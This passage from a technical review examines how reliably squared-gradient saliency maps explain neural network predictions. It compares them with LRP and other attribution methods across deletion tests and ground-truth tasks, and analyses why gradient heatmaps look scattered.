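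One could also design a test that suits squared gradients, by adding tiny random errors to pixels and checking whether the output changes most when the errors are in the highest-scoring ones. Squared gradients would pass almost by definition, so passing would be little evidence of their value as explanations. The deletion test is more informative for someone who reads a bright pixel as one that the prediction depends on, because removing such a pixel should change the prediction.

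### Transformers and language models

The photograph studies by Samek and Hooker used convolutional networks, and recent deletion tests on vision transformers often leave out plain gradients. *DAVE* (2026) and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compare gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and versions of LRP, but not the plain gradient. *What Pixels Are Enough?* also deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first, so a method does well if the class probability stays high. This measures how well a method identifies pixels the network doesn't need, which is different from how well it finds the few most important ones.

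*HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 methods on 10 architectures and finds that no earlier method is reliable on every family of vision transformers. It also examines Faithfulness Correlation, which removes random groups of inputs and checks whether the change in the output matches their total relevance. The results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method where the measure could be calculated. A score on this measure would therefore not be evidence for or against squared gradients.

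Deletion raises the same difficulty for language models as for photographs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce text unlike what the model normally receives, so many programs replace them with a neutral token.

*ICE* (2026) tested explanations of several language models in different languages by altering the text in two ways. Its faithfulness scores ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gradient-based explanations reached 66% in Hindi, but one French result was 15.8%, which the paper calls "anti-faithful". Tokenization didn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 breaks up Hindi words far more than French ones. *ICE* concludes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, data set and type of alteration. The two text studies by Arras and colleagues each used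 one small network and one English data set, so their finding that LRP beats squared gradients may not hold for current language models.

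## Tests on tasks where the relevant inputs are known

Deletion tests alter an image to measure which pixels mattered, and the alteration itself can affect the result. Researchers can avoid this by building a task in which they decide which inputs determine the answer. They then train a network on the task and check whether its heatmaps highlight those inputs. The inputs stay intact, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement for deleted pixels.

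The answer key lists the inputs that matter to the task, though, and the network may rely on others. Birchfield's network, for example, seems to have treated an empty corner as evidence against "car". A well-designed test leaves few such clues. A squared-gradient heatmap can also differ from the key and still measure the slope correctly.

### Arithmetic and infection

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to add or subtract two numbers in a list. Each item had two entries, one holding a random number and the other a zero. The two relevant numbers were in the first entry of their items, and all the others were in the second. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task and tested them on 2,500 lists of 13 or 14 items. The networks made almost no errors, so bad predictions could not account for bad explanations.

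A good method should give all the relevance to the two numbers. For addition, the relevance of each number should rise with its value. For subtraction, the relevance of the second number should fall as its value rises, with a correlation of −1.

The study gives no figures for squared gradients because they performed poorly. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a companion chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), also omits them. Their poor performance is easy to explain for addition. A network can solve the task by adding up all the first entries, since these are zero except at the two numbers. The derivative with respect to every first entry is then 1, so all 14 items get the same squared-gradient score, and the two that matter get only 14% of the total. These derivatives are correct, because raising any of the zeros would raise the sum. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative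 by its entry and recovers the two numbers exactly.

Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember which number came first. The table shows the average results:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates get nothing | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
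| Setting one item to zero | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| LRP, gates get a proportional share | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), in which neurons called gates multiply other neurons' signals to control how much passes through. LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it controls. Giving all the relevance to the signal worked almost perfectly. When relevance was divided in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal, the two relevant input numbers received about the same share as if relevance had been spread evenly over all the items.

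Setting items to zero had worked well for addition. Arras and colleagues suspect that it failed here because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training, a problem that also affects deletion tests.

Passing the arithmetic test doesn't make a method reliable elsewhere. The companion chapter reports that the successful LRP rule did worse when the LSTM had more than one memory cell. It also describes a simple game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. When a modified LSTM learned to predict the final reward, the same LRP rule gave the moneybag no relevance, because the moneybag affected the prediction by opening a gate and this rule never gives relevance to gates. Two rules that had failed at subtraction, including the proportional one, did give the moneybag relevance.

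Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a task about the spread of a disease instead of arithmetic. Their network receives a group of people, some of them sick or immune, and the links between them. A sick person infects everyone at the other end of a non-virtual link, except those who are immune. The network has to predict each person's state after one step.

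In one example, a sick neighbour infects a healthy person. Squared gradients gave high relevance to the person's own initial state, because the predicted infection would be stronger if that person had already been somewhat sick. This is a reasonable account of what would change the prediction, but it doesn't explain where the infection came from. LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and to the link between them, and negative relevance to the person's initial health.

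Baldassarre and Azizpour found that all the methods identified the relevant people and links, although LRP's explanation was closer to how a human would describe the infection. LRP can miss a second sick neighbour if the network uses max pooling, which passes on only the largest signal. They compared individual cases and gave no accuracy figure, so their study can't show how often squared gradients go wrong.

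### Questions about generated images

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes a harder test, which uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten shapes on a grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the dataset records which pixels belong to that object. A method can't do well by highlighting the centre of the image or every object, because the relevant object changes with the question. The network answered 98.2% of 39,761 such questions correctly, and the main comparison uses only the ones it got right.

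The study scores heatmaps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. Both are 1 for a perfect heatmap.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, objects over 1,000 pixels | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
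| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Arras and colleagues chose the best version of each method for each measure. The gradient's mass accuracy of 0.49 is for a map of fourth powers, because they squared the derivatives and then squared them again when combining the colour channels. They also tried the usual sum of squares, which did no better. For rank accuracy, they used the largest absolute derivative at each pixel, which puts the pixels in the same order as the largest squared derivative.

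The gradient did far better than chance. The average object covered 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or 2.6%, yet it received about half of the heatmap's total. Another 17% fell on other objects and 34% on the background, compared with 11% and 4% for LRP. Most of what the gradient misplaced was therefore on the background, which contains no information about the answer.

The gradient's results also varied widely between questions. The study shows heatmaps for three questions that the network answered correctly and with the most confidence. The gradient's mass accuracy on these was 0.25, 0.10 and 0.85, while LRP's was at least 0.94 each time. A single gradient map can therefore be much worse than the average suggests.

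The answer key leaves out shadows, which may help the network recognise a shape, but this can't explain the difference between the methods. An object's colour is visible only on the object itself, and the results hardly changed for questions about colour, with 0.49 for the gradient and 0.87 for LRP.

A bigger concern is that Arras and colleagues tuned the methods on the same questions they used to compare them, and LRP had many more settings. One of its standard rules performed very poorly when applied to every layer. A user who doesn't know which inputs are relevant might choose that rule, so 0.85 is closer to the best LRP can do than to what a user should expect. Samek, one of the colleagues, is also an inventor of LRP. Still, LRP's advantage over the gradient doesn't depend on an elaborate combination of rules, because another rule reached 0.80 when applied to every layer.

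When the network answers wrongly, a heatmap that misses the relevant object may still be correct. In one example, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". None of the heatmaps, including the gradient's, put an appreciable share of their total on the ball. Arras and colleagues concluded that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. Scoring the heatmaps against the ball would have penalised them for correctly showing the network's mistake.

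### Gradients on an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks placed one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which gives no information about the class. They called the data set BlockMNIST, after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

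Researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a simpler fully connected network, then ranked pixels by the size of the derivative of the predicted class's score. For both networks, the gradient highlighted the uninformative block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient for one image highlights places where the informative features appear in other images. If the digit is at the bottom, the gradient also highlights the top because many training images had their digit there. The researchers also proved that this happens on a simplified version of the data, for a network with one hidden layer and infinitely many neurons.

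A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an image has ten positions, one of which contains 1 or −1 while the other nine contain 0. The class is the sign of the nonzero number, which can be anywhere. The function

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀

classifies every image correctly. But all ten derivatives are 1, so 90% of the squared-gradient total falls on empty positions. As in the addition task, this is correct about the slope.

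Shah and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, on images altered within a fixed distance of the originals to cause as much error as possible. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit and suppressed the uninformative block.

The ten-position example suggests one possible reason. If the image contains a 1, lowering every input by 0.11 changes the sum from 1 to −0.1 and reverses the decision. A network can resist this by ignoring small values:

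f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(x_i − 0.5) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.5)]

This function also classifies every original image correctly. After the same attack, its score is still 0.39. Its derivative is 1 at the nonzero number and 0 at the empty positions, so the squared-gradient map shows exactly which input determined the class. Both functions fit the original data, and only the attack gives a reason to prefer the second. Real networks are much more complicated, so this example shows what could happen rather than what happened in the experiment.

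To find out whether ordinary images have the same problem, Shah and colleagues developed a measure called DiffROAR. It builds on the remove and retrain procedure of Hooker and colleagues, but compares the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked ones:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

For each of the two accuracies, they kept only the high-ranked or only the low-ranked pixels, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network on the result. A positive value means that the high-ranked pixels contain more useful information, and a negative value means that the low-ranked pixels do. A random ranking gives zero on average.

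The researchers used four image collections: house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a ten-class version of ImageNet. For a fully connected network trained normally on house numbers, DiffROAR was positive at every k below 100%. Other normally trained networks did much worse, and the researchers conclude that the assumption that larger gradients mark more relevant pixels can fail badly for normally trained networks. The assumption held consistently for adversarially trained networks.

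The relevant pixels in these images aren't known, and a retrained network can still learn from the positions of the pixels that remain. Comparing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it. At k = 50%, the two sets of remaining pixels are exact complements, so their positions carry much the same information, but at 10%, one set may trace an object while the other is spread over the background. BlockMNIST is therefore clearer evidence that gradients can highlight uninformative pixels, while DiffROAR suggests that this also happens with more ordinary images.

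### A change of strategy in an Atari game

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to follow a network as it learned to play the Atari game Breakout. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel to get the ball behind the wall. LRP maps from successive stages of training showed the network's focus shifting as it adopted this strategy.

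A game provides weaker ground truth than an answer key, because its rules determine what earns points but not which pixels a network uses to choose a move. Observers have to infer the strategy from how the network plays, and a tunnel can affect the outcome even if the network isn't responding to it. The result supports LRP because its maps matched a change that observers could also see in the play, but that alone doesn't show that LRP is better than squared gradients.

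### Results in favour of gradients

The gradient has done better in some tests. Shah and colleagues cite work by Yang and Kim, who also built test images and found that several other methods were more likely than plain gradients to highlight irrelevant features. The gradient's rank thus depends on the task and on which methods it is compared with.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) compared the average absolute gradient on an object's pixels with the average on the background. In a small convolutional network, the average was higher on the object in 91% to 100% of images, typically by a factor of about 3.5 to 9.

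However, Cohen and Gilmore had added a fixed rule to this network, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The rule adjusts each neuron's output according to the values around the same position in the layer's input, and training can't change it. Without the rule, the network's gradients favoured the object much less, and on a collection of handwritten characters they favoured the background.

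Training also unexpectedly made the unmodified network's gradients less concentrated on the object. On handwritten digits, the average gradient was about 12 times higher on the digit than elsewhere before training, but only about 3 times higher afterwards. A heatmap that favours the object is therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned, since an untrained network can produce one too.

Cohen and Gilmore recognised this problem and checked the maps with a test that doesn't use gradients. They replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise. The modified network's accuracy fell to 60.5% with noise on the digit but stayed at 96.3% with noise on the background. The unmodified network's accuracy was 74.4% with noise on the digit and 67.0% with noise on the background, so background noise did more harm even though this network's gradient was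 higher on the digit.

They also tried the rule in a fully connected network, whose gradients again favoured the digit. But noise on the background lowered this network's accuracy to 79.8%, while noise on the digit lowered it only to 85.3%. The network's entire gradient passed through the fixed rule, which responds strongly near the edges of strokes, so the heatmap reflected that response rather than what the network mainly relied on. The result for the modified convolutional network is more convincing because its gradient and the noise test agree.

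A heatmap can be scattered even if its average value is higher on the object than elsewhere. Suppose a digit covers 100 of an image's 784 pixels, and the average gradient is 3 on the digit and 1 elsewhere. The values then add up to 300 on the digit and 684 on the background, so about 70% of the total lies outside the digit. The values within the digit can also be scattered, since their average is still 3 if ten isolated pixels have a value of 30 and the other 90 have zero.

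The maps in the experiment were less spread out than this example might suggest. Background pixels at least three pixels from the digit held 13% of the unmodified network's total gradient and 1% of the modified network's. Most of the gradient was therefore on or near the strokes, but these figures don't show whether it formed connected lines or isolated dots.

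## Why the heatmaps are scattered

Squared-gradient heatmaps of deep networks often consist of isolated bright pixels, some of them on parts of the image that have little to do with the class. Montavon and colleagues computed such maps for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, and called them "spatially discontinuous and scattered". The high scores were not concentrated on the strokes that identify each digit. In 2017, Samek and colleagues compared the sensitivity and LRP heatmaps of a photograph that GoogleNet had correctly classified as a volcano. The sensitivity map was much noisier and had large scores on plain sky.

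Both groups say the heatmaps are scattered because the method explains the function's slope instead of its value. Other researchers have proposed several causes in the network itself.

### Measuring the scatter

In 2015, Samek and colleagues saved heatmaps as image files and compared the file sizes. Compression exploits regularity, so a map of random dots needs a larger file than a map with a few connected shapes. These are the average sizes in kilobytes for the ILSVRC2012 photographs:

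| Method | PNG | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 177 | 22 |
| Deconvolution | 164 | 18 |
| LRP | 154 | 13 |

The order was the same on both collections of scenes, and the LRP heatmap had the smallest PNG file for almost every image. The relative differences were larger for JPEG, probably because that format uses most of its bits for fine detail.

Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' entropy, using a standard MATLAB function, and LRP's were again the least complex. This entropy depends only on how often each grey level occurs. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels would leave the entropy unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish a connected shape from scattered dots.

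File size depends on where the bright pixels are, but it measures a heatmap's simplicity, not its correctness. A completely black heatmap compresses best of all. Samek and colleagues therefore use complexity only as an auxiliary criterion. Their sensitivity maps for SUN397 and MIT Places had the same average size (183 KB as PNG and 25 KB as JPEG), yet in the deletion test they did worse than random order on SUN397 and at first better than random order on MIT Places.

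*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured scatter by frequency. Any heatmap is a sum of waves, with low frequencies describing broad regions and high frequencies describing changes from one pixel to the next. The researchers averaged the strength of each frequency over the heatmaps for 1,000 photographs and fitted a straight line to the result. The more steeply the line falls, the less fine detail the heatmaps contain.

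Heatmaps from methods that use the gradient had more power at high frequencies than heatmaps from methods that cover or alter parts of the image and rerun the network. This comparison is weak evidence of which maps are right. Occlusion, for instance, assigns one score to all the pixels under a mask, so its maps are coarse for any network.

### Does explaining the slope cause the scatter?

Squared-gradient heatmaps are not always scattered. If the weights of a linear function f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i are largest in the middle of the image and fall off gradually towards the edges, its squared-gradient map is a single connected spot. With random weights, the map is noise. Sensitivity analysis describes the slope in both cases, so the difference must come from the function. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, whose gradients highlighted only the digit, suggest that the same is true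 of deep networks.

A function that is smooth in the sense of calculus can still have a scattered heatmap. For example, the gradient of a linear function with random weights never changes, but its derivatives vary randomly from pixel to pixel. Smoothness limits how much the gradient changes when the input changes, not how much the derivatives of neighbouring pixels differ at one input.

Explaining the slope rather than the value is not the cause of the scatter, because methods that explain the value produce it too. Gradient × input conserves the score in a ReLU network without biases, but Muzellec and colleagues show that its maps are also noisy. In an area of even brightness, such as the sky, the method multiplies every derivative by nearly the same number, so the pattern of the gradient barely changes. On handwritten digits, however, gradient × input gave more complete maps than sensitivity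 analysis.

Even LRP can produce noisy maps. Montavon and colleagues show a noisy map from a fully connected digit network, and it became much cleaner when they averaged the maps of slightly shifted copies of the image. In a convolutional network with α = 3, negative relevance also appeared seemingly at random, although the rule is meant to conserve the score.

A method can produce less scattered heatmaps without explaining the score. Deconvolution's values don't add up to the score, and Samek and colleagues consider their relation to it unclear, yet its heatmap files were smaller than those of sensitivity analysis on every collection.

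As the critics say, LRP usually gives cleaner heatmaps than sensitivity analysis for the same network. But the two methods also use different rules to send signals back through the layers, and that difference may be why LRP's maps are cleaner.

### Gates that switch on and off

Samek and colleagues described one such difference in 2015. As a neuron's input sum passes through zero, its output changes gradually, but its ReLU abruptly starts or stops passing the signal backward. They concluded that the gradient is "strongly local" and contains mostly local features, such as details that would make a given car look more like a car, and few features of the whole object. Neither deconvolution nor LRP has this abrupt switching.

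Montavon and colleagues illustrate the jump with f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs, which ReLUs can compute as follows:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

When x₁ is larger, the function equals x₁ and the squared-gradient scores are (1, 0). When x₂ is larger, they are (0, 1). Moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) leaves the output at 1.01 but swaps the scores.

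Montavon and colleagues consider this a defect, because they want nearly equal inputs to have nearly equal explanations. They call this property explanation continuity and measure violations of it by the largest value, over all pairs of inputs x and x′, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the relevances, and the denominator is the distance between the inputs. For the two inputs above, these are 2 and 0.014, so the ratio is about 141. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other from opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

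LRP can avoid the jump with a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. This rule gives (0.51, 0.5) at the first input and (0.5, 0.51) at the second, a ratio of about 1.4. But LRP's simple rule gives (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01), the same as gradient × input. Each pair adds up to the output of 1.01, so conserving the score doesn't guarantee continuity, which depends on the rule.

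Montavon and colleagues saw the same contrast in a trained digit network. They moved a handwritten 2 slowly from left to right and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's score for "2" changed continuously, but the sums from sensitivity analysis varied strongly from one position to the next. The sums from LRP, with α = 2 and β = 1, changed gradually.

In these examples, the explanation jumps between similar inputs, which is different from scatter within one heatmap, but the max function connects the two. If x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels of almost the same brightness, the heatmap shows one in white and the other in black. An image network contains many neurons close to their switching points, and neighbouring pixels can feed neurons on different sides of those points.

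### Gradients that lose their structure with depth

Montavon and colleagues also attribute the scatter to the network's depth, citing *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017). The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the gradient can jump wherever two pieces meet.

Balduzzi and colleagues studied this in untrained networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

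They also proved that, in such untrained networks, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. The proof assumes that half the neurons in each layer are active for each input, and that a quarter are active for both. So half the neurons that are active for the first input are also active for the second. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two gradients have in common, which brings the correlation down to about 0.001 after ten layers.

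Skip connections slow this loss considerably. For a network of 100 layers with skip connections and batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1. Scaling down what each layer adds by a factor of ten raises the predicted correlation to 0.7. In experiments with convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on small photographs, gradients came to resemble noise much faster without skip connections, as the theory predicts.

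This explanation of scattered heatmaps has two weaknesses. The analysis describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to decrease during training. It also compares the gradients at different inputs, while a heatmap compares the derivatives of different pixels at one input. Either set of values can be irregular when the other is not. If f depends only on the image's average brightness, every pixel has the same derivative, so the heatmap is uniform even if the gradient changes sharply between images. The linear function with random weights has the same gradient at every input, but its heatmap is noise.

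A link is still plausible in convolutional networks, because they apply the same filters at every position. If slightly different patches of an image activate very different sets of neurons, the derivatives of neighbouring pixels may also differ a lot. Balduzzi and colleagues didn't measure this.

### Max-pooling and strides

Muzellec and colleagues traced the scatter within the image to the layers that reduce its resolution. When a max-pooling layer sends a backward signal of 8 to a block of 2 by 2 neurons, one neuron receives 8 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give each neuron 2. Max-pooling thus inserts zeros between the nonzero values, and this happens again at each max-pooling layer in the network.

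Strides have a related effect. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, so in one dimension a filter of width 3 covers every second position twice and the positions between them once. If all the weights and incoming signals are 1, the derivatives alternate between 2 and 1, and the squared scores between 4 and 1. In an image, the squared scores are 16, 4, 4 and 1 in every block of four pixels, which makes a regular grid even though the filter weights all its inputs equally. With a stride of 1, every position away from the edges gets the same score.

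The researchers followed the gradient from the output of ResNet50, a widely used image network, back to its input. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly stable in between. The pattern was much the same in an untrained copy of the network. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the high frequencies weakened, though some remained, perhaps because of strides.

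VGG16, an older network with fewer layers, behaved similarly. Its convolutions smoothed the gradient somewhat, and each max-pooling layer then made it rough again. A max-pooling stride of 1 added less fine detail than a stride of 2, and increasing the stride to 4 made no clear difference.

This is the best evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the researchers changed the suspected part of the network and the gradient changed with it. That part can't be the whole cause, since some scatter remains with average pooling. High-frequency power also doesn't measure whether the bright pixels are on the object or in the sky.

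If this explanation is right, vision transformers should have smoother gradients, because they have no max-pooling layers. Muzellec and colleagues examined one and found that filtering out high frequencies improved its heatmaps less than it improved those of the convolutional networks. They take this as a sign that the transformer's gradients are already smoother, but suggest that a different mechanism may be involved and don't settle the cause. Standard vision transformers also use a smooth function in place of the ReLU, so the comparison can't separate the effect of max-pooling from that of the ReLU's gates.

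Noise is still a practical problem in newer work. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use gradients to find which parts of a training image influenced the prediction for another image. For a ResNet-18, they reduced noise in each map by averaging over 50 noisy copies of the training image. Their maps show the gradient of a measure of influence instead of a class score. That measure already contains gradients with respect to the weights, which may make the maps noisier than ordinary ones. The study doesn't investigate where the noise comes from.

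### Irrelevant features that stay in the network

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) criticized the many methods built on untested explanations of the noise, and argued that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A pixel can have a nonzero derivative only if at least one chain of active neurons connects it to the output. If a patch of background activates some neurons in every layer, the gradient can reach that patch.

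The gradient also does not depend on how strongly a neuron is active. In the three-input network, for instance, the squared-gradient scores stay at 0, 1 and 9 when x₂ falls from 1 to 0.001 and the third hidden neuron barely responds.

To test whether networks filter out background, Kim and colleagues marked the object in each of 100 correctly classified small photographs. They then switched off neurons in the hidden layers in random order, either those at the object's position or those at the background's. Switching off the object's neurons reduced the correct class's lead much more. But when they inspected the hidden layers, they saw no great difference in how often the network kept object and background features. This is only an impression, because they left counting the active neurons to future work.

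They also traced the noise through Inception v4, a deep image classifier. In the upper layers, irrelevant regions such as the uniform background behind a cigarette lighter had small gradients, which grew as the backward pass multiplied them by each layer's weights. But the gradients on the object go through the same multiplications, so growth alone doesn't explain why the background gradients reach a similar size.

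The explanation accounts well for high scores on the background, but less well for why those scores form isolated dots, since a feature that passes through the network could also produce an evenly bright area. Gates and pooling are more plausible causes of the dots.

### Weights that cancel the background

Even a linear model, which has no gates, pooling or depth, can give background pixels high scores. Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, take up an argument by Haufe and colleagues in which the input is the sum of a signal, which varies with the quantity to predict, and a distractor, which doesn't. A good model has to cancel the distractor, so its weights depend on the distractor and don't simply show where the signal is.

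Two pixels are enough to demonstrate this. Let y be the quantity to predict and d the brightness of the background, which varies independently of y. The first pixel contains both, and the second contains only background at half strength:

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d/2

The function f(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ predicts y perfectly. Its squared-gradient scores are 1 and 4, so 80% of the total goes to the second pixel, which contains no signal. If the second pixel had the background at full strength, the best weights would be 1 and −1 and the two scores would be equal, even though the signal would still be only in the first pixel.

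Explaining the output's value instead of its slope doesn't help. With y = 1 and d = 10, the pixels are 11 and 5, and gradient × input gives them relevances of 11 and −10. These add up to the correct output of 1, but the pixel without signal receives almost as much relevance, in magnitude, as the other. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports that Kindermans and colleagues make the same criticism of integrated gradients, which also follow the weights.

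Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually share their lighting and background colour, so a network can cancel these out by subtracting one pixel from another. The weights then vary in size and sign over short distances, and the heatmap varies with them. This is a plausible source of scatter, but the argument is about linear models and doesn't show how much of the scatter in a deep network comes from it.

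The second pixel contains no information about y by itself, so its high score will mislead someone looking for the signal. The score does make sense if the question is which pixels the model's output depends on, because setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 11.

### What squaring adds

Some of the scatter comes from the last step of the calculation, squaring the derivatives, which increases the contrast between pixels. If a network's derivatives were normally distributed with a mean of zero, the 10% of pixels with the derivatives largest in magnitude would account for about 26% of the total absolute value and 44% of the total square.

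The effect on the picture is even stronger. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with such derivatives, the largest would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations from zero, and the median absolute value is 0.67 standard deviations. After scaling to the maximum, a typical pixel has about 16% of full brightness in a map of absolute values but only 2.5% in a squared map. The map of absolute values therefore looks mostly grey, while the squared map shows a few bright dots on black, although both rank the pixels in the same order.

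Squaring can't explain the file sizes that Samek and colleagues measured, because they used the norm over the colour channels without squaring it. Squaring the maps would probably make them compress better without making them any more accurate, because most of each map would be nearly black.

Squaring can also hide irregularity. Neighbouring derivatives of 3 and −3 both become 9, so a pattern whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel appears as a connected bright area.

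### Is the scatter a true fact about the network?

Kim and colleagues describe an earlier hypothesis that the pixels which seem to be scattered at random are in fact crucial to the network's decision. This hypothesis has some merit. Backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so a small enough change to a pixel with a high heatmap value affects the network's output more than the same change to a pixel with a low one. Tiny alterations computed from the gradient can also make networks misclassify images, which shows that the gradient's fine structure can matter in practice.

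Kim and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training a network on small photographs whose upper left corner they had covered with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, and the network's accuracy barely fell. The gradient in the patch was still consistently nonzero across the test images. They conclude that gradient maps can be misleading, but add that not all noise need correspond to irrelevant features.

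The derivative may still be correct, as with the uninformative blocks of Shah and colleagues. Training did little to make the network ignore the patch completely, and if the network's score changes slightly with the patch, a map of the derivative has to show that.

Muzellec and colleagues give a different argument against the fine detail. They used a first-order Taylor expansion to predict how ResNet50's output changes with its input, once with the full gradient and once with only its low frequencies. The two predictions had nearly the same error, which was much lower than with a shuffled gradient or no gradient. They infer that the high frequencies are uninformative noise.

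That inference depends on how the image changes. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 3 and −3, and a strong blur turns both into 0. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, the score stays the same, as the blurred gradient predicts. If only the first pixel brightens by that amount, the score rises by 0.3, but the blurred gradient still predicts no change. Fine detail in the gradient therefore matters for changes to single pixels but not for changes that affect whole regions, such as a shift in lighting.

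The finding about untrained networks is stronger evidence against the idea that the scatter reveals how a network decides. If random weights produce about as much fine detail as trained ones, much of the scatter must come from the architecture. The scatter would then describe the network's slope accurately but reveal little about what the network has learned.

The derivative can also be exact but have no practical meaning. A pixel in an ordinary digital photograph has 256 possible brightness levels, so it can't change by less than one level. If a gate switches before the change reaches that size, the derivative is accurate only for changes too small to occur in such a photograph. An analyst can check this for a given image by changing a high-scoring pixel by one level, rerunning the network and comparing the change in the score with the change expected from the derivative.

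## Whether the scatter can be removed, and what the cleaner map explains

If a derivative holds only for changes too small to occur in a real photograph, one remedy is to measure the slope over larger changes. Researchers have also filtered fine detail out of the gradient and trained networks whose gradients are less scattered. All three methods still use the gradient as the explanation, but the cleaner map may describe a different function or network from the one the user asked about.

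### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to every pixel of an image, compute the gradient for the noisy image, repeat this n times and average the results:

M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ contains independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values gave them the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Muzellec and colleagues needed 47 seconds to explain 100 images using noisy copies, compared with 0.8 seconds using the plain gradient.

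The average is an estimate of the gradient of a smoothed function, defined as the network's average score over all noisy versions of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

To differentiate f_σ, shift x_i by a small h. The average score changes by the average of f(x + ε + h·e_i) − f(x + ε), where e_i is a step of length 1 in input i alone. Divided by h, this difference approaches the derivative at x + ε unless the noisy input lies exactly on a corner, which has probability zero. A ReLU network also has a largest slope that the quotient can't exceed, so the limit and the average can change places:

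∂f_σ/∂x_i = E[∂f/∂x_i (x + ε)]

With finitely many copies, the average still contains a random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In the three-input network at (2, 1, 0), noise with σ = 0.1 leaves the gradient almost exactly at (0, 1, 3), because few noisy copies cross a corner. With σ = 1, the gradient becomes (0.54, 0.62, 1.87). The first input's derivative becomes positive because 13.6% of the copies have x₁ between 0 and 1, where the slope is 4. The smoothed function equals 5.52 at (2, 1, 0), while the original equals 5.

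Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small to see. The derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. They therefore expected averaging to reduce the noise, since it removes fluctuations of this kind. But averaging can't remove scatter that is the same in every copy. For a linear function with random weights, for example, the SmoothGrad map is exactly as scattered as the plain one.

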